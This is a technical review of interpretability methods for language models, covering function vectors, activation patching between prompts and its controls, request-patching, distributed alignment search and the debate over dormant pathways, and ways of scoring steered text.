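A sceptic could say that the vector for capital cities doesn't encode a task. Perhaps it only makes the names of capitals more likely, and the model then picks the one that fits the preceding word, "Netherlands".

There is some support for this. Todd and colleagues passed their vectors straight to the model's final step, which turns a state into word scores. The vector for capitals gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the one for plurals gave "cards" and "stocks". *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses a simplified linear model to explain why this could happen. In that model, one half of the state holds inputs and the other half holds outputs, so a vector built from examples contains a mixture of their answers and decodes to words of the same kind.

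Todd and colleagues tested whether such words are enough to produce the effect by constructing new vectors that matched only the top 100 decoded words. The new vector reached 58.1% accuracy on capital cities, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 4.8% on opposites, compared with 48.2%. A push towards likely answers may therefore explain much of the effect for capitals but almost none of it for opposites.

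The push matters most in classification, where the answers come from a short list. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* separates task recognition heads, which push towards the list of labels, such as "positive" and "negative", from task learning heads, which favour the correct label over the others. In a Llama model, removing the top 3% of task recognition heads cut the share of answers that were on the list from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of task learning heads cut that share by only about 10 points, but accuracy fell by about 30 points. Vectors built from the task recognition heads raised accuracy without examples to the level reached with examples, while vectors from the task learning heads helped less. The task learning vectors worked better on a task of writing film reviews, which has no list of labels.

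Some of the effects are difficult to explain as a push towards a set of answers. After a sentence asking for a synonym, adding GPT-J's vector for opposites raised the share of opposites from 2.4% to 52.7%, although synonyms and opposites are much the same kind of word. Todd and colleagues also combined vectors for tasks on lists of countries:

last capital = last item + first capital − first item

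The combined vector made GPT-J name the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% with ten examples. The capitals of the first and last countries come from the same set of answers, so the vector must also encode which country to use. The arithmetic failed for other tasks, such as translating the last word into French (6%, compared with 45% with examples).

Nadaf also argues against the sceptic that his vectors hold instructions and not answers, because they decoded to incoherent fragments even for tasks with over 90% accuracy. That is plausible, but he added many of the vectors in early layers, and later layers could still use them to make particular answers more likely. He saw something like this in one Mistral model. After he added the vector for the colours of objects, the right colour was among the ten most likely words at an intermediate layer in 92% of cases, up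 from 1%.

For relations between words, a function vector is best described as encoding "a task in a given format". The French vector that turned "salty" towards a French word for "sweet" carried both the relation and the language. For classification, the vector may mostly push the model towards the permitted labels. Some tasks may have no such vector. When Li and colleagues asked models to count the fruits or colours in a list of three words, vectors taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave, although the models clearly learned from those examples.

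## Moving a head's activation into another prompt under matched controls

Function vectors come from heads that researchers chose because their output can restore a task in another prompt. Most claims about individual heads start from ablation instead. Suppose that removing a head makes a model worse at sums, that a probe can read "addition" from the head's output, and that putting the normal output back repairs the damage. These results may not be enough to conclude that the head represents addition. Quirke (2026), in *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer*, tested whether heads with all three kinds of evidence could carry a computation into a different prompt, and none clearly did.

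### Four kinds of evidence

Besides readability and selective necessity, which combines necessity with specificity, Quirke considers two other kinds of evidence:

- Repair: after ablation, restoring the head's normal output in the same prompt brings performance back.
- Transfer: moving the head's output from a prompt that asks for computation A into one that asks for B pushes the model towards A.

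Restoring an ablated head's output puts back everything the ablation removed, which may include the numbers, the wording and the answer format as well as the operation. This confirms that the missing output caused the damage, but does not show which part of the output the model needed.

It is more informative to ask where in the text the repair works. Quirke restored each head's output separately over the prompt and over the positions where the model produces its answer, and calculated

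recovery = (damage after ablation − damage left after restoring) / damage after ablation

In the Qwen model, the leading arithmetic head had a recovery of 1.00 at the answer positions and 0.02 over the prompt. It seems to support the right answer while the model is writing it, so it is unlikely to register which operation the prompt specifies. It also may not be specific to arithmetic. When Quirke counted wrong answers instead of measuring log-probabilities, removing this head raised the error rate by 9.2 percentage points in arithmetic and by up to 10 on other tasks, mostly clock questions.

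The study used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and five families of computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits (such as odd or prime), dates, and clock times. Quirke ranked heads by ablating them one at a time, much as Bair and colleagues did. Removing the top five heads was cleanly selective in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and family. The transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15, so its results are far from complete even for these three models.

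Probe accuracy was nearly useless for choosing between heads. A simple probe could identify a prompt's family from the selected heads' outputs with 76% to 93% accuracy, but random heads from the same layers separated the families as well or better.

### Clock arithmetic in Qwen

Clock questions in Qwen look like a strong case for localisation. Removing the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats (natural-log units) on clock questions and by at most 0.486 nats on any other family. A fall of 1.875 nats leaves an answer with about 15% of its original probability, and a fall of 0.486 nats leaves it with about 62%.

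The leading head, L0H0, also passed the repair test. Restoring its output over the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 6%. Its output therefore matters mainly while the model reads the question, as it would for a head that detects "add" or "subtract".

The transfer test takes the head's output from an addition prompt, such as "What time is it 3 hours after 5:00?", and inserts it into a subtraction prompt, such as "What time is it 3 hours before 5:00?". If the head carries "add", the model's answer should move from 2:00 towards 8:00. Quirke found that the addition answer's log-probability rose by 1.209, which more than triples its probability and, without a control, would suggest that the head carries "add".

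Quirke then repeated the test with source and target prompts that asked for the same operation but differed in context or wording. The source prompt's answer rose by 1.338, slightly more than when there was a new operation to transfer. The patch also reduced the share of prompts on which the correct answer ranked first, from 62.5% to 50%. When Quirke scored several kinds of answer separately, the source prompt's own answer, the answers that its operation would give and some impossible answers all rose together.

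This may be because L0H0 is in the first layer, where a head's input is only the words themselves, with no processing by earlier layers. Moving its output across a whole prompt probably carries over much of the source prompt's wording, which would make many answers in the same style more likely.

### What each control rules out

| Control | What the source and target prompts share | Rival explanation it tests |
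|---|---|---|
| Same computation | The operation, but not the context or wording | The patch carries general context |
| Same answer | The correct answer, but not the operation | The patch carries the answer itself |
| Same prompt | Everything | The patching procedure disturbs the model |
| Matched random | Not applicable: a random change of the same size replaces the patch | Any change this large would have the effect |

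The same-answer control tests whether a head carries the task or the answer. Suppose the target prompt is "Which is smallest: 9, 12, 14 or 15?" and the source prompt asks for the largest of the same numbers. If patching makes 15 more likely, the head may have carried either "largest" or "15". The control uses a source prompt with the same answer as the target, such as "Which is largest: 2, 3, 7 or 9?". Patching will now make 9 more likely if the head carries answers, but will still make 15 more likely if it carries "largest".

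Patching Mistral's top five heads for comparing numbers lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 64.5% with the original patch and from 72.5% to 60.0% in the same-answer control. A carried answer would have helped in the control, so the patch must have affected the model in some other way. Quirke reads this as a broad transfer of context, which is plausible. But a carried operation would also lower accuracy in the control, so it would help to know which wrong answers the model gave as well as its accuracy.

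The same-prompt control replaces an activation with an identical copy, so a working program should produce almost no change. This catches errors in the code. It does not show that the model can absorb an activation from a *different* prompt without disruption, and usually it can't quite. As Eftekharizadeh notes in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), any foreign activation moves the output by some amount, whatever it represents. The relevant quantity is the excess over a control that lacks the variable in question:

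specific effect = effect of the patch − effect of the matched control

For the clock head, this is 1.209 − 1.338 = −0.129.

A random control can be too weak for this purpose. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that an expert favoured a particular wrong option, and looked for a direction through which the hint affected the model's later explanation of its answer. In one model, the direction had a clearly larger effect than a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the apparent result came from the fitting procedure rather than the content of the hint.

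Patches can also change an answer by wrecking the model's output. *Test, then Route* (2026), which studies how models follow "if" rules with two possible answers, therefore counts a changed answer only when the two permitted answers together keep at least 30% of the probability. Quirke instead requires that a different answer rank first after the patch and that the effect be larger than in the same-computation control.

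### How the other heads did

The table gives the eight heads and groups of heads for which repair worked from the prompt and Quirke reports a transfer test:

| Model and family | Heads moved | Recovery over the prompt | Change in source answer (nats) | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | L0H0 | 0.82 | +1.209 | Control rose more |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 | No effect |
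| Llama, comparison | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.015 | Almost no effect |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Mistral, dates | Top five | 0.98 | −0.006 | Almost no effect |
| Mistral, comparison | L8H1 | 0.95 | +0.126 | Control had a similar effect |
| Mistral, comparison | Top five | 0.83 | +0.088 | Control lowered accuracy more |

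Only three of the eight heads needed a control to rule them out. Moving the other five heads' activations into another prompt had almost no effect or shifted the answer the wrong way, even though restoring their normal output repaired nearly all the damage from removing them. Quirke suggests that such heads may be stabilisers, which keep the model's processing of a prompt stable without storing a choice of operation that could be transferred to another prompt. A simpler explanation could also fit the results: these heads carry part of the choice, but the rest of the model outweighs their contribution.

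The results show that necessity, readability and repair together do not imply transfer, because L25H12 in Mistral is a clear counterexample. Removing it selectively harmed date questions, and restoring it over the prompt repaired all the damage, but moving it into another prompt had no effect. Eight overlapping cases are much weaker evidence of how often heads behave this way.

### Reading zero out of 32

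Quirke also tested transfer on composed arithmetic, where a problem combines operations. Transfer succeeded in 0 of 32 cases, with an upper 95% confidence bound of 0.109 on the success rate.

The bound comes from asking how high the true success rate could be without making the result very surprising. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 32 failures is (1 − p)³². Setting this to 2.5%, the upper tail of a two-sided 95% interval, gives

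p = 1 − 0.025^(1/32) ≈ 0.109

A success rate above 10.9% would produce 32 failures in a row less than 2.5% of the time. Lower rates are compatible with the data. If transfer worked in one case in 20, there would still be a 19% chance of seeing no successes in 32 attempts. The result rules out a patch that works a fifth of the time or more, but not one that works occasionally. Bringing the upper bound on the success rate below 1% would take nearly 370 failures in a row.

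The calculation also assumes that the 32 cases are independent. If many of them share numbers or wording, they contain less information than 32 independent cases would, and the true bound is higher. The bound also doesn't apply to other heads or models. The table above contains six heads that Quirke moved individually. They are not a random sample of heads that pass the repair test, but even if they were, the same formula for 0 out of 6 would give an upper bound of 46%.

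### Could the test have found a transferable state?

A confidence bound describes how often a particular intervention works, but it cannot show whether a transferable state is missing or the intervention is unable to move one. To distinguish these cases, researchers use a positive control, an intervention that should succeed if the test is sensitive enough.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses both kinds of control to test whether a proposed mapping between the activations of two language models is correct. The experimenters disturb an activation in one model, translate the disturbance through the mapping, apply it to the other model and compare the changes in the two models' outputs. The test accepted the genuine mapping in all four configurations and rejected all of the deliberately wrong ones. A criterion based on similarity and reconstruction scores had accepted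 12 of 20 wrong mappings.

Even with its positive controls, Quirke's main test might miss a transferable state in a full-sized model. The controls worked when the target prompt didn't specify a task, so the inserted state only had to supply one. In the main experiments, the target prompt already specifies a task, which the inserted state has to override. The only other success was in a two-layer toy model that Quirke trained from scratch, and only with one of three random seeds.

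Function vectors also behave differently in open and filled prompts. The vectors that Davidson and colleagues built from instructions worked in prompts without examples but performed poorly in prompts with ten shuffled examples. Todd and colleagues' vector for opposites worked even after a request for a synonym, so a vector can override a stated task, but one that works in an open prompt won't necessarily do so.

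Quirke came close to a positive result in one Qwen head, which the ablation screen had not selected. A few directions in its output seemed to carry information about ordered choices, such as largest or earliest. Strengthening this signal at a later layer raised the source answer by up to 0.222 nats, and strengthening it more had a larger effect. But it changed no answers on ten prompts where the model was nearly undecided, and same-answer controls could move the output by a similar amount. Quirke rightly does not count this result as proof that the test is sensitive.

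The failed transfers undermine the claim that these heads carry a choice of operation that can be moved into another prompt, but they don't prove that the heads lack one. The fairest verdict is therefore "not established", which Eftekharizadeh recommends for any intervention that fails its control.

### Request-patching

Moving a task between prompts can work very well. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) studied retrieval tasks, in which a prompt contains some text and a request for one item from it. They used 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and 15 tasks that included questions about stories, translation and code.

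Each prompt contains a text, C, and a request about that text, R, so the source prompt's answer is R₁(C₁) and the target prompt's answer is R₂(C₂). The researchers copied the whole residual stream at the last token, at one layer, from the source run into the target run. They then checked whether the model output R₁(C₂), the answer to the source's request when applied to the target's text.

For example, suppose the source prompt tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city, while the target prompt tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the character's name. In Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers, the outcome depended on the layer:

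| Layer patched | Answer | What the patch carried |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Bob, R₂(C₂) | Nothing that changed the answer |
| 15 to 16 | Paris, R₁(C₂) | The request |
| After 27 | Valencia, R₁(C₁) | The finished answer |

Variengien and Winsor call the middle result request-patching. When they patched at the best layer, the model gave the combined answer as accurately as it normally answers such questions. In 98 of the 106 model-task pairs where the model could already do the task well, patching gave the combined answer at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives a correct answer. Most of the exceptions seem to involve a simple pattern-copying task in large models, perhaps because those models read the pattern and complete it in overlapping layers.

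This design already serves much of the purpose of the same-answer control. "Paris" is not the answer to either original prompt, so the patch can't have produced it by carrying over a finished answer. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026), by contrast, moving a state between two sums succeeds only if the model outputs the source prompt's total. That criterion can locate a finished answer, but it can't show that an operation has moved, because both prompts ask for addition.

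Variengien and Winsor also checked whether the patched model worked normally. They wrote a third prompt that combined the target's text with the source's request, and compared the later layers' behaviour on this prompt with their behaviour after patching. After patching, attention heads contributed on average 11% less to the answer, and MLPs contributed 5% more. The patch therefore seems to trigger much the same process as a real question.

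Request-patching can counteract misleading text in a prompt. Adding a passage that distracted Pythia-12B from the question reduced its accuracy to 15.5%. Patching in the request from a single trusted prompt raised it to 97.5%.

### Task, component or controls

Stricter controls do not explain why Quirke's transfers failed and request-patching succeeded. In five of the eight cases in Quirke's table, the transfer had no positive effect for controls to account for, and request-patching also passed a demanding test.

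The tasks differ more, because a retrieval prompt already contains the answer the model has to find, whereas clock arithmetic requires the model to work out something new. This difference may matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's heads also failed on Quirke's comparison questions, which are close to retrieval in that they ask the model to pick one of four listed numbers.

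The choice of component is a more convincing explanation. Copying the residual stream at the last token replaces everything the model has computed there so far, whereas copying one head's output replaces one contribution among hundreds. Suppose ten heads each add one unit in favour of "subtract". Replacing one head's output with its output from an addition prompt still leaves "subtract" ahead by nine units to one, but copying the residual stream after all ten heads replaces all ten contributions.

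Variengien and Winsor's closer look at Pythia-2.8B supports this. The clean division between layers did not extend to individual heads. Only 18% of the components that contributed most to the answer were the same from one prompt to another, compared with 83% when they repeated the measurement on the same prompts. Some heads retrieved the city only when it had a particular name, such as Cusco. When they made every head attend to the text as it would for the new question, the new answer reached an average probability of only 0.14, compared with 0.69 for request-patching. A researcher who tested only a few heads could easily have missed a state that was present in the model.

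Groups of heads can carry a task between prompts. Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to find an item of a given kind in a list. They took the query states of certain heads, which determine what a head attends to, from a prompt such as "find the fruit" and moved them into a prompt that asked for a vehicle from a different list. Moving one head's state often had too little effect, because other heads and backup mechanisms counteracted the change. Moving the states of 79 heads together, less than 2% of the total, made the model choose the fruit in the new list 86.3% of the time, while moving those of 79 random heads never did. Transfer still worked 80% of the time when the source list contained no fruit, so the heads were not carrying an answer.

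These heads were also necessary, since blocking them cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while blocking random heads left it at 99.6%. The same heads can therefore be necessary and have states that transfer, but Sharma and colleagues selected heads whose states transfer, whereas Quirke selected heads whose removal hurts performance. How researchers select heads may matter as much as how many they move.

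Transfer also depends on the layout of the prompt. When the question came before the list, moving the same heads' states had almost no effect. Sharma and colleagues found evidence that the model then marks matching items as it reads them, which makes searching the list at the end less necessary. A test using only this layout would have found little transfer, even though the same heads transfer well when the question comes after the list.

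Quirke's attempts therefore probably failed where those on retrieval succeeded mainly because the researchers moved different components and chose them differently, with the task also contributing. A direct test would be to copy the mid-layer residual stream between Quirke's own prompts, using different numbers in the source and target to distinguish a transferred operation from a copied answer. If that worked where moving the heads had failed, the models would have a representation of the chosen operation that can be moved between prompts but that those heads do not carry on their own.

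## Patching a single direction and the dormant pathway problem

Copying a head's whole output, or the whole residual stream, moves everything stored there, as probably happened with the clock head in Qwen. If a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, as the linear representation hypothesis holds, researchers can try to move the concept alone. Let h be the activation in the target prompt, h_source the activation at the same place in the source prompt, and v a direction of length one. The patch is

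h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h)v

The formula gives the target the source's amount of v and leaves every direction at right angles to v as it was.

Some researchers calculate v from averages, but many train it with distributed alignment search so that the patched model gives the answer that fits the source prompt. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed in a part of the model that seems to play no role in the task. A successful patch is therefore not necessarily better evidence of localisation than moving a whole component, even though it seems more precise.

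### A pathway that opens only under the patch

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first tracks the concept, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second drives the output, but it is 0 on every ordinary input. The target activation is h = (−1, 0), the source activation is h_source = (1, 0), and the direction is v = (1, 1)/√2. Then v·h = −1/√2 and v·h_source = 1/√2, so the patch adds √2·v, which is (1, 1):

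h′ = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes. Replacing the whole activation gives (1, 0), so the second coordinate stays at 0 and the output does not change.

Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. Patching either one alone doesn't change the output, because later computation doesn't depend on the first and the two prompts don't differ along the second. Patching the diagonal direction does change the output, because it turns the prompts' difference along the first direction into a change along the second. A researcher who tested only the diagonal would conclude that the model uses it to carry the concept, even though the patch created the connection between the concept and the output.

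This can easily happen in a transformer's MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden numbers, then uses a matrix to compress them into the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation, three quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on anything later, but they can still vary with the concept.

### Name order in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task, known as indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues had found that a few heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name (John) came first or second, and that the name-copying heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 is between these two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing.

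The source and target prompts differed only in the order of the names, so a successful patch should make the model prefer the repeated name. The researchers measured how far the patch closed the gap between the two names' logits:

1 − (gap after patching / gap before patching)

One direction was trained in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer, and both were tested on new names and sentence templates. A score of 0% means that patching had no effect, and a score above 100% means that the patched model tends to prefer the wrong name.

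| Reduction in the logit gap | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP results resemble the two-coordinate example. Patching the whole activation moved the answer slightly the wrong way, while patching one direction within it closed nearly half the gap. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot influence anything. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Since a random layer has learned nothing about names, finding such a direction is not evidence that the original layer learned anything about them.

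No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so the researchers used a stand-in for the disconnected part: the directions that three of the name-copying heads do not read. Removing that part made little difference. The trained direction was also similar to the one that most affects where those heads attend (a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions).

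These comparisons double as checks that other researchers can run on a trained direction:

- Remove whatever the next matrix ignores and patch again.
- Patch the whole component.
- Compare how well the disconnected part and the rest of the direction separate the two kinds of prompt.
- Find out which components write to the direction and which read from it.

Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because a signal at a given token position can bypass an MLP but not the residual stream.

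### Facts and rank-one edits

The same researchers trained directions in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL to change the facts the model recalls, for example making it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Patching these directions often worked, but removing their disconnected part eliminated the effect, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

They then showed that the fact-editing method ROME does something very similar. For edits in layers 20 to 35, they could construct a single-direction intervention that closely matched ROME's effect. When they removed the disconnected part of these directions, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

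This could explain Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing a fact does not predict where ROME can rewrite it, because the new answer can enter through a dormant pathway.

### Is it an illusion?

The developers of distributed alignment search disagreed with this account. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the check for a disconnected part can reject a correct direction. Their example is a toy network from the original paper, which copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

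hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The third unit carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) should be the right direction. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 also makes the network output the source's number, and this is the supposed illusion. Wu and colleagues split the right direction, (0, 0, 1), into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not. If x is 1 in the target and 5 in the source, patching along the full direction gives 5. Patching along only the first part gives 1.8, so the output moves by only a fifth of the intended amount.

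That figure depends on a detail of scaling. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter than one, and the patching formula requires a length of one. After rescaling, the patch gives 5 again. (A footnote in the reply states that rescaling would make the direction look worse, but the arithmetic goes the other way.)

Even so, the check fails in this network. With rescaling, the illusory direction also gives 5. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct direction keeps. The output depends on only one direction, so the parts of these two directions that affect it differ only in length. The check is more informative in GPT-2, because the MLP output there depends on up to 768 dimensions. Still, Wu and colleagues are right that a large disconnected part is not in itself a sign of error, since natural activations also vary in directions that don't affect the next step.

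They also object to the logit gap as a measure, because lowering a name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the gap without changing the answer. Patching the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the repeated name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Their own search reached about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so counting changed answers would have correctly led a researcher to the residual stream.

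GPT-2's logit gap is seldom that small, though. It averages about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and closing 46.7% of it lowers the odds to about 6 to 1. Three components with effects of that size could together change the answer. The logit gap is therefore better for detecting a partial contribution, and the count of changed answers is better for judging whether patching one place is enough.

The factual recall experiment is more vulnerable. The researchers trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues note that such a direction may only return the source prompt's answer and would probably not work for other facts. This objection is weaker against the analysis of ROME, a method meant to change one fact at a time.

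Beneath these points is a disagreement about what counts as part of the mechanism. The two-coordinate example has an equally valid description in terms of two other quantities:

a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b = (h₂ − h₁)/√2

The output, h₂, equals (a + b)/√2. On ordinary inputs h₂ is 0, so b = −a. Both quantities track the concept and affect the output, but their effects cancel on these inputs. Patching along v changes a and leaves b unchanged, which breaks the cancellation. The same arithmetic can therefore be described as the patch switching on a dormant pathway or as the patch stopping two active pathways from cancelling.

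Wu and colleagues see such cases as discoveries about distributed representations that a good method should be able to make. Makelov and colleagues accept that cancelling signals are possible but consider them unlikely here. They argue that an MLP layer is likely to contain such a pair whenever it lies between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it, and that it would be surprising if the model used all of these layers. Their argument assumes that heads and MLP layers are meaningful units, because a researcher free to mix their activations can make almost any direction look natural.

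For a localisation claim, the case against the MLP direction seems stronger. If two signals always cancel, the layer contributes nothing to the answer through them, whether or not we call them a mechanism. The two sides are also closer in practice than their language suggests, since both found the name-order signal in the residual stream. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the version that Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published at the ICLR conference.

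### When a part does more than the whole

Even in the residual stream, patching the trained direction had a larger effect than patching the whole activation (140.7% compared with 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show why this doesn't imply that the direction isolates the concept and leaves out interference. For small changes, the effects of patching a direction and patching everything orthogonal to it add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the activation moves the output the opposite way. In the two-coordinate example, v has an effect of 1, the direction (1, −1)/√2 has an effect of −1, and the whole has an effect of 0.

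They also calculate how large the excess can be. Suppose the output responds to a single direction, which is the same for all prompts and lies at an angle θ to the average difference between source and target activations. The largest effect that any one direction can have, as a multiple of the whole activation's effect, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

This is 1.5 at 60° and about 3.4 at 80°. The direction that achieves it lies halfway between the other two, as the diagonal does in the two-coordinate example. Distributed alignment search is usually trained to raise the probability of the source's answer, so it favours directions of this kind.

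In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, patching a trained direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Searching in the residual stream is therefore not enough to prevent inflated effects. Across 14 models, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess at this state by changing only the training objective. They trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead of producing the largest effect possible.

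They recommend comparing every trained direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place, because that patch involves no training. This comparison is limited because the sum of effects is exact only for small changes, and because patching whole activations at only some positions can have a larger effect than replacing the whole input. In Pythia-410M, patching two words of a review had about 120% of the effect of replacing the whole input.

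*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) instead divides the activation space into parts that depend on each other as little as possible, regardless of how much a patch changes the output. In the two-coordinate example, a and b depend on each other completely, so an objective like this would not favour separating them.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

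Distributed alignment search was designed for causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. An alignment map re-expresses an activation so that each of the algorithm's variables has its own coordinates. Researchers swap one variable's coordinates between two prompts and convert the result back into an activation. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often the network then gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap. If the map is linear, swapping a variable amounts to patching one or more directions.

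Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
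- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, if an activation identifies the input, a flexible map can compute the algorithm's answer from it and then output an activation that produces that answer. The answer comes from the map, much as the truthfulness came from the trained edits at random heads.

The experiments go further than the theorem by dropping its last assumption. Sutter and colleagues took Pythia models with random weights, which cannot identify indirect objects. They trained non-linear maps from these models to an algorithm that can, and interchange accuracy reached 100%.

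In a small three-layer network trained to compare pairs of inputs, the choice of map also changed where the algorithm's variables appeared to be. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. Accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps, so the evidence for a location came partly from restricting the maps to linear ones.

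A map could score perfectly on one test set without working in general, as accuracy was low when the training and test sentences about indirect objects used different names. It therefore helps to test maps on new material, and to run the same search on a network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also suggest using linear maps where there is reason to believe that the model represents the feature linearly, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. As Pythia-410M learned the task, linear maps matched the model's own performance more closely than flexible maps did. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may supply part of the answer.

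### Activations that the model never produces

In the two-coordinate example, the patched activation (0, 1) never occurs on an ordinary input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is a common side effect of interventions. Suppose a model's activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside it. The paper also reports a shift away from natural activations in real models when adding average differences, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and using distributed alignment search.

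Such a shift is harmless to many claims if the later layers ignore it. It is what Grant and colleagues call pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. In one of their examples, a small network chooses class A when any of three units is active, and otherwise class B. The third unit outputs h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ if this is positive, and 0 otherwise:

| | Activations | Third unit |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 for both |
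| Class B | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 for both |

The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit is now at 0.5 and the other two are inactive, so the network outputs class A through a unit that is never active on natural inputs. Adding the same vector to the other class B activation also produces class A, but through the first unit, which the network normally uses for that class. Both patches count as successes, so the 100% success rate doesn't show that they work through different units.

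One proposed remedy is a training penalty that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same values of the algorithm's variables. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the patched activations' shift away from natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on a version of the penalty alone cut the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. However, the penalty reduces harmless and harmful shifts alike, and a small shift can still activate a hidden pathway.

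Distance from natural activations is also a poor warning sign. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which successful patches depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying these patches, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the others.

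Liu and Chen propose a test of what happens after the patch. They rerun the model while keeping each later MLP unit within its range on natural prompts with the same answer, and measure how much of the decision disappears. The score was 0.82 or higher when the planted pathway pushed individual units out of their range. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination of their values was unusual.

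They also ran the test on models without planted pathways, which gives some idea of how common the problem is. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on units outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for subject–verb agreement when the researchers barred distributed alignment search from using the direction that actually carried the information. All these patches were in the residual stream, so the low rates support the advice to search there. The results do not show how often trained directions inside MLP layers give misleading results, and the test can miss pathways whose units all stay within their natural range.

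## Generated words as evidence that a feature carries a concept

Patching a direction tests whether it can move an answer from one prompt to another. Researchers more often try to find out what a direction represents by steering with it and reading the output. If adding a direction makes a model write about the sea, they call it an ocean feature. This evidence is easy to gather and often striking. But a direction can add the expected words without carrying the concept, or the reverse.

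### Scoring steered text

The simplest measurement is a count of concept words. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) paired each sparse autoencoder feature with a list of 20 tokens and measured how many of those tokens appeared on average in steered texts of up to 20 tokens.

A plain count rewards a model for writing "ocean ocean ocean", so other researchers ask a second language model to judge the text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, had the judge give 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the user's instruction and for fluency. They combined the three marks with a harmonic mean:

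score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

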